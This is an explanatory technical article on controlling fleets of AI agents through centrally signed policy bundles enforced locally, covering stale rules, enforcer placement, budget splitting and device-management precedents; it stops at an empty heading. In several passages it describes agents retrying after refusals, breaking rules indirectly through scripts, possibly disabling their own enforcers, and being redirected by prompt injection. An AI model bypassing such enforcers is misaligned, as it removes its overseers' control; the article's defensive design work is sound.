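# Central policy distribution and local enforcement in fleets of AI agents

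## What it means to separate policy distribution from enforcement

Central policy distribution with local enforcement is a way to control many AI agents. An organisation writes its rules in one place and sends out copies. A program beside each agent, or beside each tool the agents use, checks every proposed action against its copy and allows or blocks it. This program is an enforcer, and the central party that writes, signs and publishes the rules is the policy authority. The idea is older than AI agents. By 2001, network engineers had a vocabulary for applying it to devices such as routers.

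### Agents, tool calls and fleets

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Most current agents are built around a language model, which developers connect to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for these tools and the code that connects them to the model.

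A tool call is an agent's request to act outside the model, such as by running a command or writing to a database. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a formal description of the inputs it accepts, and the model can choose which tool to call and with what inputs. Another program has to carry out the request, so an enforcer can block it before that program runs it.

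Reviewing an agent before it starts work does not show which calls it will make. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent told to prepare a quarterly report. It may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' data from the web and email the result, and it may take different steps on the next run. Telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to do so, but does not block the email if the model tries to send it anyway.

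A fleet is all the agents meant to obey one policy authority, even if they come from different teams and run on different models. The running example is a company with 2,000 agents, each making 2 tool calls a second. Together they make 4,000 calls a second, or about 346 million a day. No staff could review each of these calls, so a program has to allow or deny nearly all of them. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, which is sensible advice when one person is watching one assistant.

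### The four roles in access control

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource. Its practitioners divide the work into four roles, with names that are clumsy but widespread. Westerinen, Schnizlein and colleagues (2001), in *Terminology for Policy-Based Management*, defined two of them for computer networks. All four appear in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing access rules, and the US standards institute explains them more plainly in NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (2014). (ABAC is attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to characteristics of the people, programs and resources involved rather than to a list of names.)

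- The policy administration point is where people create, test and store the rules.
- The policy decision point evaluates the rules that apply to a request and computes an answer.
- The policy enforcement point stands in the path of the request, obtains the answer and acts on it.
- The policy information point supplies the facts that the rules mention, such as an agent's department or the kind of data in a database. These facts are the attributes.

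The four points are functions, and one machine can perform several of them. NIST describes two arrangements for a large organisation. A central service can decide every request and send the answers to the enforcement points, or local decision points can draw on a central store of rules. Central distribution with local enforcement uses the second arrangement. The policy authority administers policy centrally, and the enforcer both decides requests and enforces the decisions.

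The information point is split between the centre and the enforcers. The authoritative record of which department owns an agent usually belongs at the centre, but an enforcer that requested it at every call would again have to wait on the network. NIST's solution for urgent or disconnected decisions is to fetch attributes in advance and keep copies. Like local copies of the rules, these can go out of date. An enforcer with this morning's rules can still make a wrong decision because its record of an agent's department is from last week.

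### One rule, from its author to a blocked call

Suppose someone in the payroll department writes "no agent may write to the payroll database". NIST calls such a sentence a natural language policy and warns that it may be ambiguous. Before a program can apply it, somebody has to decide which of the company's databases are payroll databases and what counts as writing. Changing a row certainly counts, but it is less clear whether restoring a backup does. The result is a digital policy, a rule that a machine can evaluate: deny the request if the requester is an agent, the resource is labelled "payroll" and the operation is an insertion, an update or a deletion. This rule works only if the labels are correct. If a colleague has copied the payroll tables to a server that nobody labelled, the rule does not protect the copy.

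The policy authority tests the rule and puts it, with all the others, into a policy bundle, which is a versioned, digitally signed package of rules. To sign the bundle, the authority uses software that computes a short value, the signature, from the bundle's exact contents and a secret number called the private key. The authority also gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the contents, and the check fails if even one character of the bundle changes. Each enforcer downloads the bundle, checks the signature and loads the rules into memory so it can apply them.

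Later, a manager asks an agent to correct an employee's bank details, and the agent proposes a tool call to update one row of the payroll database. The enforcer intercepts the call and translates it into the terms of the rules: agent number 1,412, the operation "update", this particular database. It looks up the database's label in its local copy of the attributes and finds "payroll". Two rules apply. One denies the update, but an older one allows finance agents to write to any finance database. OASIS provides several methods for settling such conflicts. Under one of them, "deny-overrides", a single denial outweighs any number of permissions, so the enforcer drops the call, records what happened and returns an error to the agent.

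Besides "Permit" and "Deny", a decision point under the OASIS standard can return "NotApplicable", for example when no rule covers the request, or "Indeterminate", for example when the evaluation fails. The designer has to choose in advance what the enforcer will do in those cases.

An agent may keep trying after a refusal. The Model Context Protocol sends tool errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This is useful when a date was in the wrong format, but after a policy refusal it also gives the agent a reason to look for another way to do the job. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to run its own code could in principle call a tool directly and bypass the check, and they list this as an open problem. How far a designer can prevent such workarounds depends on where the enforcer runs.

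### Three places to make the decision

The company could instead have handled the payroll rule by sending every proposed call to a central service for a decision, which Westerinen and colleagues call outsourced policy. For the example fleet, the service would have to make 4,000 checks a second. The great advantage of this arrangement is that once the authority changes the rule, every agent's next check uses the new version. Because the service receives calls from all the agents, it can also apply rules that depend on what several of them are doing at once.

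Central enforcement makes every action wait for a network round trip. If that takes 50 milliseconds, an agent making two calls a second spends a tenth of its time waiting. Many agents can tolerate this because language models are already slow; Kaptein and colleagues expect that evaluating even a hundred or so rules would add little to the time the model takes. Dependence on the network seems a more serious problem than the delay, because when the central service goes down, all 2,000 agents either stop or carry on unchecked. Central enforcement also reduces privacy, since the service receives information about every proposed action, including salaries and bank details.

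At the other extreme, the company could build the rule into each agent, as an instruction to the model or as a check in the agent's own code. The decision then takes almost no time, needs no network and discloses nothing to the centre. But changing a rule is slow, because it means editing and redeploying every agent, and the company has to trust that every team did it. OASIS describes the same problem in large companies that configured each of their systems separately. Changing the security policy was expensive and unreliable, and it was virtually impossible to get a single view of the safeguards in force. Kaptein and colleagues add an objection specific to agents, which is that checks inside an agent run under the agent's own authority, so nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of it.

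Combining central rules with local decisions, called provisioned policy in the older vocabulary, is meant to keep the fast decisions of built-in rules while leaving control of the rules at the centre. *OPA Management APIs and Architecture* describes a working example, Open Policy Agent (here "agent" means a small helper program, not an AI). An operator runs a copy of it next to each service that needs decisions. Each copy holds the rules and the data they refer to in memory, so it can respond quickly without depending on a distant server. It receives bundles of rules from the centre and sends back logs of its decisions. In the example fleet, if each agent had its own enforcer and each enforcer checked for new rules once a minute, the centre would handle about 33 requests a second instead of 4,000. The contents of a call need not leave the machine for a decision, although the logs will reveal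 any contents the operator chooses to include.

| Arrangement | Delay per action | When the network fails | Privacy | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision at the centre | A network round trip | The fleet stops or runs unchecked | The centre receives every proposed call | Immediate, at the next check |
| Rules built into each agent | Almost none | Decisions continue | The centre receives nothing | Slow: every agent needs an edit |
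| Central rules, local decisions | A brief local check | Decisions continue on the last rules received | The centre receives only the logs | As fast as each enforcer gets the new bundle |

The last row has two weak entries, both because the enforcer works from a cache, a local copy of the rules that it keeps so it does not have to fetch the original each time. Designers give each copy a time to live (TTL), which is how long the enforcer may use it before renewing it. With a TTL of one hour, an enforcer that fetched its rules at nine o'clock must renew them by ten.

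If a local enforcer cannot get current rules from the central policy service, it must either fail open, letting the agents continue, or fail closed, blocking them until it can get the rules. A company might reasonably fail open for an agent that reads the canteen menu and fail closed for one that can make payments.

Westerinen and colleagues noted that a system may combine outsourced and provisioned policy, and some recent designs mix central and local work in other ways. Kassem, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, propose one for organisations that share data and models. A user sends evidence, such as a data owner's signature or proof of payment, to a policy engine, which checks it against the rules and issues an approval for a particular operation. The program guarding the data verifies the approval without processing the rules,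 so it doesn't need to be reconfigured when they change. Here too, an approval can outlast the rules it was issued under, unless it expires or the program checks with the engine again.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping rules outside the agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a shared enforcement point checks each pending action, whether a screen click or a program call, while the rules and records are kept elsewhere. The system classified 97.62% of 1,220 cases from a public benchmark correctly. It caught 96.59% of the unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones, and new rules took effect without any change to the agents. That error rate on safe actions would still be a nuisance in a fleet that makes 4,000 calls a second. Part of the system's work is judging meaning, though, which is harder than matching a label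 and an operation, as the payroll rule does.

Chen and colleagues also describe a leak that the payroll rule would miss. An accounting agent reads payroll records, a finance agent puts the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. No agent has written to the payroll database, and each step looks ordinary by itself. To catch the leak, an enforcer needs information about what the other agents did earlier, which its own copy of the rules does not provide.

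### A valid signature on an old rule

In a variation on the payroll example, the policy authority signs version 41 of its bundle on Monday, which still lets finance agents write to the payroll database. At ten o'clock on Tuesday, someone discovers that forged emails have been persuading agents to redirect salaries, and the authority signs version 42, which bans such writes. Most enforcers load it within a minute, but one has lost its connection and still has version 41. At five past ten, an agent beside that enforcer proposes to change an employee's bank details. The enforcer allows the call because version 41 permits it, and that bundle is unaltered and has a valid signature from the authority.

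Version 41 is now a stale policy, a local copy of rules that the authority has since changed or withdrawn. Its signature is still valid, which shows who issued the rules and that the text is intact. The signature cannot show that the rules are still current, because it was computed before the authority changed or withdrew them. Staleness is the central problem of this design, and the older standards leave most of it to the operator. OASIS specifies how to evaluate a rule but not how to distribute it. Open Policy Agent defines interfaces for distribution but does not supply a central service.

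A short TTL limits the damage but does not remove it, because a fleet of this size makes 240,000 calls a minute. Until the TTL expires, an enforcer that has received nothing since Monday cannot distinguish a centre with nothing new to send from a connection that has failed or that an attacker has cut.

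## Choosing what is decided locally and where the enforcer sits

Even with the latest rules, an enforcer will make mistakes if a rule depends on facts missing from its records, and it will miss any action that does not pass through it. The designer therefore has to decide which rules to leave to local enforcers, based on the information each rule needs, and where to run those enforcers.

### Sorting rules by the information they need

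Kaptein and colleagues write a rule as a function, π(A, P, s*, Σ), that gives the probability that an action breaks the rule. A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across the organisation. Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. A few rules, such as a requirement that every agent have a named owner, depend only on A. The enforcer can check those once, before a task starts, so they add no delay to individual calls.

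When deciding what to leave to a local enforcer, it helps to separate the facts in the shared record from the running totals. A copied fact about a person or a document is usually still right a few minutes later, but a running total changes with every purchase.

| What the rule depends on | Example | What the enforcer must hold | Where to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | No agent may delete a production database | The rule itself | Locally |
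| The agent's earlier steps | No outside email after reading salaries | A short record of the task | Locally, if one enforcer handles all the agent's calls |
| Organisational data | Personnel files go only to personnel staff | Current labels for people and documents | Locally with a fresh copy, otherwise centrally |
| A total across the fleet | No more than $10,000 of purchases a day | A share of the total | Locally within the share, centrally beyond it |

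*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents. A program could check 29% of the rules against a single event, such as a command or a file access, while 16% depended on the order of events or the flow of data. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned reasoning or style, which no such program can check. Only about a quarter of the checkable rules named every command and path they referred to. For instance, "Run the full test suite before committing" means a different command in each project. A payroll department's rules would divide differently, but a central author will often be unable to specify such details, so somebody close to the work will have to fill them in.

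To enforce rules about an agent's earlier steps without rereading its history, which can run to thousands of steps, Kaptein and colleagues keep a compact state vector for each task. It holds a handful of values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. Suppose an agent reads a salary record, and the enforcer raises the sensitivity value from 1 to 3. When the agent later proposes an email to a customer, the enforcer needs only that value to apply a rule against outside email above level 2. The update takes the same time however long the history is. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but the argument is sound for rules of this kind. However, the vector holds only what somebody thought to record. If the centre sends out a new rule about agents that have read web pages, the enforcer cannot apply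 it properly to a task already under way, because it did not record whether the agent had read any.

A single sensitivity number can also block too much. Once an agent has read a salary record, the rule stops every later email to a customer, including unrelated ones. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a graph of which messages and tool results fed into which later events, and traces the links backwards before an action. A rule can then block an outside email only if both an untrusted document and a secret file contributed to it. This helps mainly when there are several agents or separate conversations, because the monitor treats each model output as depending on everything in that model's conversation.

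The monitor was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document or web page to redirect an agent. Adding the monitor to a prompting defence cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 62.5% compared with 83.7%, though under a coarser information-flow policy they completed only 33.2%. On a separate customer-service benchmark, the median check took less than a millisecond. Total running time rose by about 6% on AgentDojo but by as much as 104% in a small data-leak test, partly because blocked agents called the model again to retry.

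### When a correct rule lacks the facts

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. Personnel staff had left the reference sheet there temporarily, and it contains pay guidance that only they and managers may read. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response reveals this restriction.

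Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases of this sort, 60 that lead to a violation and 60 safe ones, around an invented company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. They hid the decisive fact from the agent in every case. They ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and people reviewed all 600 runs. Each model committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The instructions told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rates. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky runs, but the reduced rate ranged from 25% to 85% across models. Newer models may follow such rules better, but they would still lack the label on the file.

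An enforcer that scanned only visible content did little better, catching 40% of the violations, though nearly all its alarms were correct. Wu and Gong then gave an enforcer the company's full records of people, documents and projects. This enforcer applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the records and checks seven conditions on the result, such as whether the recipient still works with the company. It classified 93.0% of runs correctly, with five false alarms and 37 missed violations. They built the records to be complete, so this is close to the best such an enforcer could do.

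In a further test, people and documents were deleted from the records at random. With complete records, the enforcer caught every violation. With 90% of the entries it caught 86.8% on average, and with half of them 51.6%. Keeping every entry but removing the labels for how widely people and documents could share information cut the figure to 40%. There were no false alarms at any point, so missing facts led the enforcer to allow violations but never to block safe work.

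An unlabelled personnel file therefore gets past a correct rule, as the unlabelled copy of the payroll tables did. A designer can make the enforcer deny requests about unlabelled files, though this will stop some legitimate work. Denying those requests does not help when a label is wrong or outdated, because the enforcer cannot tell it from a right one. Data therefore needs its own expiry time. An enforcer that renews its rules every minute but its staff list every night can let agents send files to former employees for most of a day.

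### Dividing a fleet-wide total

Suppose the company limits its 2,000 agents to a combined $10,000 of purchases a day. If every enforcer has its own copy of the running total, the fleet can overspend. When the total is $9,990, two enforcers that read it at the same moment can each approve an $8 purchase, bringing the total to $10,006. If all 2,000 did so, the fleet would exceed the limit by $15,990. Kaptein and colleagues describe a working system with this weakness. The copies of its shared record agree only after a delay, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

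The company can instead split the $10,000 cap into 2,000 allowances of $5, one per agent, so that each enforcer counts only its own agent's spending. Total spending cannot exceed the cap, even if every network connection fails, as long as each enforcer subtracts the price before it releases a purchase, keeps its count through a restart, and never lets its agent collect a second allowance.

Delegation can easily break the last condition. If an agent starts a helper and the helper receives a fresh $5, the two can together spend more than the cap. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which budgets can only shrink as agents delegate authority, and in which a helper inherits whatever its parent has already spent. It proves that a helper's reach under these rules never exceeds its parent's. However, the proof compares a helper only with its parent, not with its siblings. If an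 agent with $3 left starts two helpers, they could spend $6 between them unless they share one counter or split the $3.

The guarantee can leave money unspent while agents that need it are refused. Suppose that one day 1,900 agents need $1 each and 100 agents need $50 each. The total demand is $6,900, well under the cap. With $5 allowances, the 1,900 agents spend $1,900, and the other 100 spend $500 before their enforcers block the remaining $4,500 of legitimate purchases, even though $7,600 is still unused. The allowances also prevent any agent from making a $6 purchase, even at the start of the day.

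Larger allowances would weaken the guarantee, since $10 each would permit $20,000 in spending. The company could do better by giving each agent $2.50, $5,000 in all, and keeping the other $5,000 at the centre in blocks of $25. On the same day, the 1,900 light spenders would never contact the centre. The 100 heavy spenders would take two blocks each, which would give them $52.50 each and use up the reserve. The cap would still hold, and the day's purchases would need only 200 calls to the centre. The centre can also take back unused allowances, but only after the enforcer has returned the money or the allowance has expired, because a disconnected enforcer may still be spending it.

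For purchases, though, I expect most companies would do better to check each one centrally, if they can rely on the network. Even 3,000 purchases a day average only one call every 29 seconds, and an extra 50 milliseconds per payment doesn't matter. Split allowances make more sense for frequent, minor actions such as database queries or routine emails. Limits that cannot be split among agents, such as a rule that only one agent at a time may reorganise the payroll database, also need a central decision.

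### Running the cheap checks first

An enforcer can apply the simple rules first and save slower methods for the calls that need them. OpenAgentFlow, the system that Chen and colleagues built, works this way. It converts every action into a common record that lists the agent, the target, the contents and so on. The record then passes through up to four stages:

- T1 compares it with explicit rules about agents, targets and dangerous operations.
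- T2 searches the contents for sensitive values, including values that any agent read earlier in the same session.
- T3 makes a local judgement about the meaning of the action.
- T4 settles the cases that remain unclear or that a rule has marked for review. In the largest test, a language model did this job.

The control plane, a separate part of the system, holds both the rules and the session history. If a contacts lookup returns a phone number, the system records where the number came from and can recognise it later in another agent's email. It does not rely on agents to report where a value came from.

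Chen and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, of which the enforcer should have denied 172. It decided 94.0% correctly but wrongly blocked 7.8% of the permitted actions. T1 and T2 alone reached 93.3%, and 99% of T2 checks finished within half a millisecond. The researchers had written rules to cover these cases, which gave simple matching an advantage. On the public benchmark of 1,220 cases, 41% of actions went on to T4, including 346 of the 352 unsafe ones. Sending every action straight to the same language model interfered with 11.4% of safe actions, compared with 2.0% for the staged system. The system did less well in live use on an Android emulator, where it blocked 82.5% of attacks in 98 recorded runs.

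At the benchmark's rate, the example fleet would send about 1,650 calls a second to the language model. A normal working day should produce far fewer, since 29% of the benchmark's actions were unsafe. Even so, the simple checks could run beside every agent, while the language model would probably have to run as a shared service. The enforcers also need to share the session history. If the accounting, finance and sales agents each had an enforcer with a private history, none could connect the customer's report with the payroll records behind it.

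### Where to put the enforcer

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for products that check agents' actions, describes four architectures. The check can run in a gateway between agents and tools, in code inside the agent program, in the kernel (the core of the operating system), or in a hook that a vendor provides for agents on its own servers. Errico also recommends checks at the tool itself when a vendor offers no hook. The specification compares the designs by reasoning about each one, without measurements.

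| Place | Information available | Who can alter or avoid the enforcer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | The user's request, the conversation and each tool call | Anyone who can change the agent's code, sometimes including the agent | Actions by code that does not call the check |
| Operating system | Commands, file access and connections of every process the agent starts | The machine's administrator | The contents of encrypted traffic and effects inside remote services |
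| Tool gateway | The tool, inputs and result of each call | The gateway's operator, and any agent with another route to the tool | Shell commands, local files and direct connections |
| The tool itself | Every request that reaches it, by any route | The tool's owner | The agent's work with other tools and the reason for the request |

An enforcer inside the agent program has the most context. It can compare an action with the user's original request, which Errico considers essential for noticing an agent that has drifted from its task. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex offer checks at this point. However, an enforcer here is also the easiest to bypass. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the checker runs only if the agent's code calls it, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the checker. A check inside the program can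 easily turn out to be voluntary, because a developer may add a new tool and forget to connect it to the checker.

A more general weakness of any enforcer on the agent's own machine is that whoever administers the machine can stop the enforcer or replace its rules. An agent running under the same account as the enforcer may be able to do the same. Running the enforcer under a separate account helps, as does keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent. For example, the monitor of Palumbo and colleagues can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the service would refuse a request that bypassed the monitor, since it would lack the credential.

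Moving the check into the operating system closes many of the gaps. ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, runs inside the Linux kernel and attaches labels to processes, files and network connections. A process that reads a file of passwords acquires the file's label and passes it to any file it then writes. A rule can block a labelled process from connecting to an outside address, even if the agent read the file through a script it had written earlier. Agents can add rules for themselves and their helpers but cannot weaken rules that were in force before they started.

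Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from 15 projects, with two compliant runs and three violating runs for each rule. In the violating runs, the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A run counted as correct if compliant work went ahead or if the agent returned to compliance after a violation. ActPlane got 75.8% of the 190 runs right, compared with 45% to 49% for three systems that checked tool calls. The difference came almost entirely from the indirect violations. ActPlane still interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a language model had translated the written rule too broadly.

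Explaining refusals helped agents correct themselves. When agents received only a bare error, they corrected themselves in 27 of 114 violating runs, compared with 86 when they received the explanation, although the kernel still detected about three quarters of the violations. In a second test, on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 that had ended unsafely without it, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe. It slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a Linux kernel build by up to 8.4%. No rule fired during those measurements, so they exclude the time agents spend recovering from a refusal.

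ActPlane's labels follow both the order of events and the flow of data, so a kernel monitor can judge whether some combinations of actions break a rule. Errico argues that it cannot, but is right that the kernel has no access to the user's intentions. The kernel also has little access to what happens inside other services. Some of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed changed a database or uploaded a file inside another service. In the payroll example, reading a salary and changing a bank account might both appear to the kernel as encrypted traffic to the same server.

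A gateway receives the same two calls in readable form, with their inputs. The company only has to give its agents a new address for their tools, and if the gateway goes down, the calls fail instead of passing unchecked. But the network must block every other route to those tools, and the gateway can't control shell commands on the agent's machine. For agents that run on a vendor's servers, the company controls neither the code nor the machine. Under Errico's specification, vendors would pause the agent before each action and wait for the customer's decision, but the customer has to trust that the hook covers every action.

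The database is the best place to enforce the payroll rule, because its permission check can deny the update whether the request comes through the gateway, from a script or from an agent that nobody enrolled. The database has no record of which web pages the agent has read, so rules that depend on the agent's earlier steps belong at the gateway or in the agent program. Agents that can write and run code also need an enforcer in the operating system.

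Errico recommends combining layers in this way, with all of them enforcing the same set of rules. Each layer then holds its own copy of the rules, and the copies update at different times. If every layer has to allow a call, a new ban takes effect as soon as one layer that can apply it has loaded it, but a new permission takes effect only after every layer has loaded it.

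## Enrolling agents and checking their compliance

An enforcer can receive new rules only if the policy authority has a record of it and a way to reach it. Companies had the same problem with staff phones and laptops, which leave the building, lose power and sometimes get lost. Most now use mobile device management (MDM), in which each device registers with a central server that can send it settings and commands. Apple builds an MDM protocol into its operating systems, and Microsoft sells a management service, Intune, that covers Apple, Android, Windows and Linux devices. Both companies document failures as well as procedures, so MDM is a good precedent to study before designing enrolment for agents.

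### How a device enrols and receives commands

An Apple device enrols by installing an MDM payload, a set of settings that tells it which server to contact and which identity to use. Apple's *Mobile Device Management Protocol Reference* lists several ways to deliver the payload, including email, a web page and automatic installation during setup. A device can hold only one payload, so it has one manager at a time. Enrolment and control then go as follows:

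1. The device contacts the server and checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right one. As Apple's *Check-in* explains, it then proves its own identity with a certificate from the payload.
2. The device sends the server a push token, which works as an address for notifications. Under Apple's *Token Update*, the server must wait for this token before it sends any.
3. When the server has a command for the device, it sends a "wake up" message through Apple's notification service. Apple states that no confidential information travels this way.
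4. The device connects to the server and asks for the command, which might be to install a profile (a file of settings).
5. The device applies the profile, reports the result and checks for another command, a cycle that Apple's *Commands and queries* sets out. It stops when the server sends an empty reply.

The notification never contains the command, so someone who forged a notification could make the device check in early but could not send it a command.

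A new device can also wait in its setup screens until the server finishes configuring it. Agents need the same precaution, because an agent that starts work before its enforcer has loaded any rules may do damage within seconds.

Notifications can fail to arrive, so devices also check in on a schedule. Microsoft gives these estimates for Intune:

| Platform | Just after enrolment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
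| Windows and Android | Every 3 minutes for 15 minutes, then every 15 minutes for 2 hours | About every 8 hours |
| iPhone, iPad and Mac | Every 15 minutes for 1 hour | About every 8 hours |

Most changes arrive in much less than eight hours, because Intune notifies online devices when an administrator changes something. *Speed where it matters* (Cabello Serrano, 2026) reports that Intune completes 90% of policy updates, app installations and device actions in under an hour, but gives no figure for the slowest 10%. If the example company's enforcers did equally well, 200 of the 2,000 would still have the old rules after an hour. Two administrators who replied to the post were less bothered by the wait than by having no way to find out why a particular device was still waiting.

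Cabello Serrano also mentions that iPhones have no check-in schedule of their own and depend on the service to prompt them. An enforcer should have its own timer, so that a lost notification only delays an update.

### Rules that the device applies by itself

Under the original protocol, the server has to direct every change. For example, to apply different settings to devices that have upgraded to a new operating system, the server queries each device for its version, waits for the responses and sends commands to the devices that match. Apple's 2021 presentation *Meet declarative device management* describes this approach as "imperative and reactive" and introduces an alternative in which the device holds the rules and determines when they apply.

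The server sends the device declarations, which come in four types. A configuration contains settings or restrictions, such as a minimum passcode length. An asset contains data that configurations refer to, such as a user's account details. An activation groups configurations and can attach a condition to them, such as the device being an iPad. A management declaration describes the organisation and the server's capabilities.

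In the upgrade example, the server sends both sets of settings in advance, with a condition on each. When the user upgrades, the device checks the conditions again, removes the old settings, applies the new ones and reports the change. It needs no command from the server, and Apple notes that this works even without an internet connection.

Each declaration has an identifier and a revision code. To update, the device downloads a list of current declarations, compares it with the ones it holds, and fetches only the new or changed ones. An activation applies all of its configurations or none of them. This prevents a policy from being partly installed, but one invalid configuration also blocks the valid ones in the same activation.

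Apple lets organisations load declarations onto devices in advance and activate them later by changing a single property, and agent fleets could do the same. The example company could give every enforcer an emergency rule set that blocks all writes to the payroll database, then switch it on with a short message. A local condition, such as an hour without contact with the policy authority, could also activate the rules, so they would take effect even if the network were down.

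Declarations are now replacing commands for some purposes. Apple (2026) calls declarative management "the new standard", and according to Appaloosa, a company that writes about device management, Apple removed the older way of managing software updates from all of its version 27 operating systems. But a device still has to connect to receive a new declaration, and until it does, it may apply an outdated policy.

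### Pending wipes and misleading reports

An administrator can order a remote wipe of a stolen laptop, but the laptop has to connect to receive the order. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune*, the wipe stays pending until the device checks in or its management certificate, which lasts a year, expires. After that the device can no longer check in, so a laptop kept offline until the certificate expires never receives the order.

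Confirmation that a device has been wiped is also unreliable. Under Apple's *Erase Device* command, the device sends one response and does not retry if that fails. Microsoft says some wipes appear as pending indefinitely because the device reset itself before reporting. The console can therefore show "pending" for both an erased laptop and a stolen one that is still intact.

Routine compliance reports have similar problems. In Intune, a compliance policy lists conditions such as encryption or a minimum operating system version, and the device evaluates them and reports its status. Microsoft describes two lenient defaults: a device with no compliance policy counts as compliant, and a device that stops reporting can keep its last status for 30 days. Administrators can change the first default and set the second to between 1 and 120 days. Thirty days may be tolerable for an unused phone, but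 an agent making two calls a second would make about 5.2 million calls in that time.

A device that reports promptly and accurately may still not be in the state the administrator ordered. For example, it cannot comply with a stricter passcode rule until its user chooses a new passcode, so Apple's declarative system reports the status of each declaration separately. Settings can also remain after an administrator deletes the profile that applied them. Android devices keep most of these settings, and Windows devices keep some, which Microsoft calls "tattooing".

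Another delay occurs when a company assigns rules to a group that new devices join automatically, for example based on their names. Microsoft warns that joining may take minutes or hours, so a device's first check-in may deliver none of the group's rules. An agent that exists for ten minutes could finish its work before it joins the group. Microsoft recommends assigning urgent policies to groups of users instead, because those groups already have their members before the device enrols. The equivalent for agents is to assign each agent to a group when its owner registers it, before it runs.

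When a device leaves management, it sends the server a message that Apple's *Check Out* describes as "best-effort". If the message fails, the device still removes its management profile, along with the managing company's restrictions, and never resends the message. The server may then go on listing a device it no longer controls.

Users have less reason to leave device management if they would lose access to company services as well as the restrictions. When an administrator retires a device in Intune, the device loses its company Wi-Fi and VPN settings along with its restrictions, and Microsoft revokes its certificates. Apple's protocol reference advises administrators to pair restrictions with capabilities to discourage users from removing the restrictions. If one profile contains both the passcode rule and the company email account, a user cannot remove the rule and keep the email. An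 agent's database password could likewise come through its enforcer, so that a developer who removed the enforcer would lose access to the database.

Retiring a device does not cancel access tokens it already holds, so its user may still be able to open Office apps. To prevent this, the services themselves have to check the device.

### Making services refuse non-compliant devices

Microsoft calls this check Conditional Access. Intune passes each device's compliance status to Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. When an employee tries to open their email, Entra ID checks the device's status and grants or blocks access. Microsoft's *Learn about Conditional Access and Intune* lists email, Microsoft 365, other online software and a company's own internal applications among the services Conditional Access can protect. It can block a stolen laptop from all of these services even if the laptop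 never receives its wipe command.

Blocking access also helps where the operating system does not enforce a rule. An iPhone under a PIN policy forces its user to set a PIN. Windows does not force a user to encrypt the disk, so Conditional Access blocks the device until the user does.

Devices without a policy count as compliant by default, but Microsoft advises companies that use Conditional Access to change this setting. Non-compliant devices must still be able to enrol, as Microsoft allows, because otherwise a new device could never become compliant.

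Conditional Access still relies on reports that may be days old. The device also evaluates itself, so malware that controlled it could send a false report. Rules for staff may also not apply to agents. Microsoft's *Require device compliance with Conditional Access* warns that policies covering users do not block service principals, the accounts that programs use. A company could require all its staff to use compliant laptops and still admit an agent from any machine, unless it wrote a separate policy for programs.

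The payroll database could use the same method by accepting only credentials that expire after five minutes, which the policy authority would issue only to agents whose enforcers report having the latest bundle. In the earlier example, the authority banned payroll writes at 10:00 on Tuesday, and a disconnected enforcer allowed one at 10:05. The agent's last credential would have expired by then, so the database would have refused the write. However, every agent would lose access to the database if the authority were down for more than five minutes.

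### Where agents differ from devices

MDM works partly because a laptop is a physical object. Windows keeps a device's Entra identity in a security chip, the TPM, so resetting the chip means the device has to enrol again. Apple's push token message includes a value that ties the device to a single management relationship, so restoring an old backup does not revive an earlier one.

An agent has no such chip. It consists of a program, instructions, settings and credentials, and an employee can copy all of them in a few seconds. If the copy includes the agent's private key, the policy authority will treat the two copies as one agent. It will accept a good report from one as evidence that the other also complies, and each may spend the same purchase allowance.

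Some agents also finish between device check-ins, which are three minutes apart even on a newly enrolled Windows laptop. One laptop may run a dozen agents, and enrolling the laptop does not enrol them all. For example, Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that when its coding agent, Claude Code, runs in Anthropic's cloud, it does not read the MDM settings on the user's laptop. Unlike phones, agents can also start helpers.

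### Enrolling an agent

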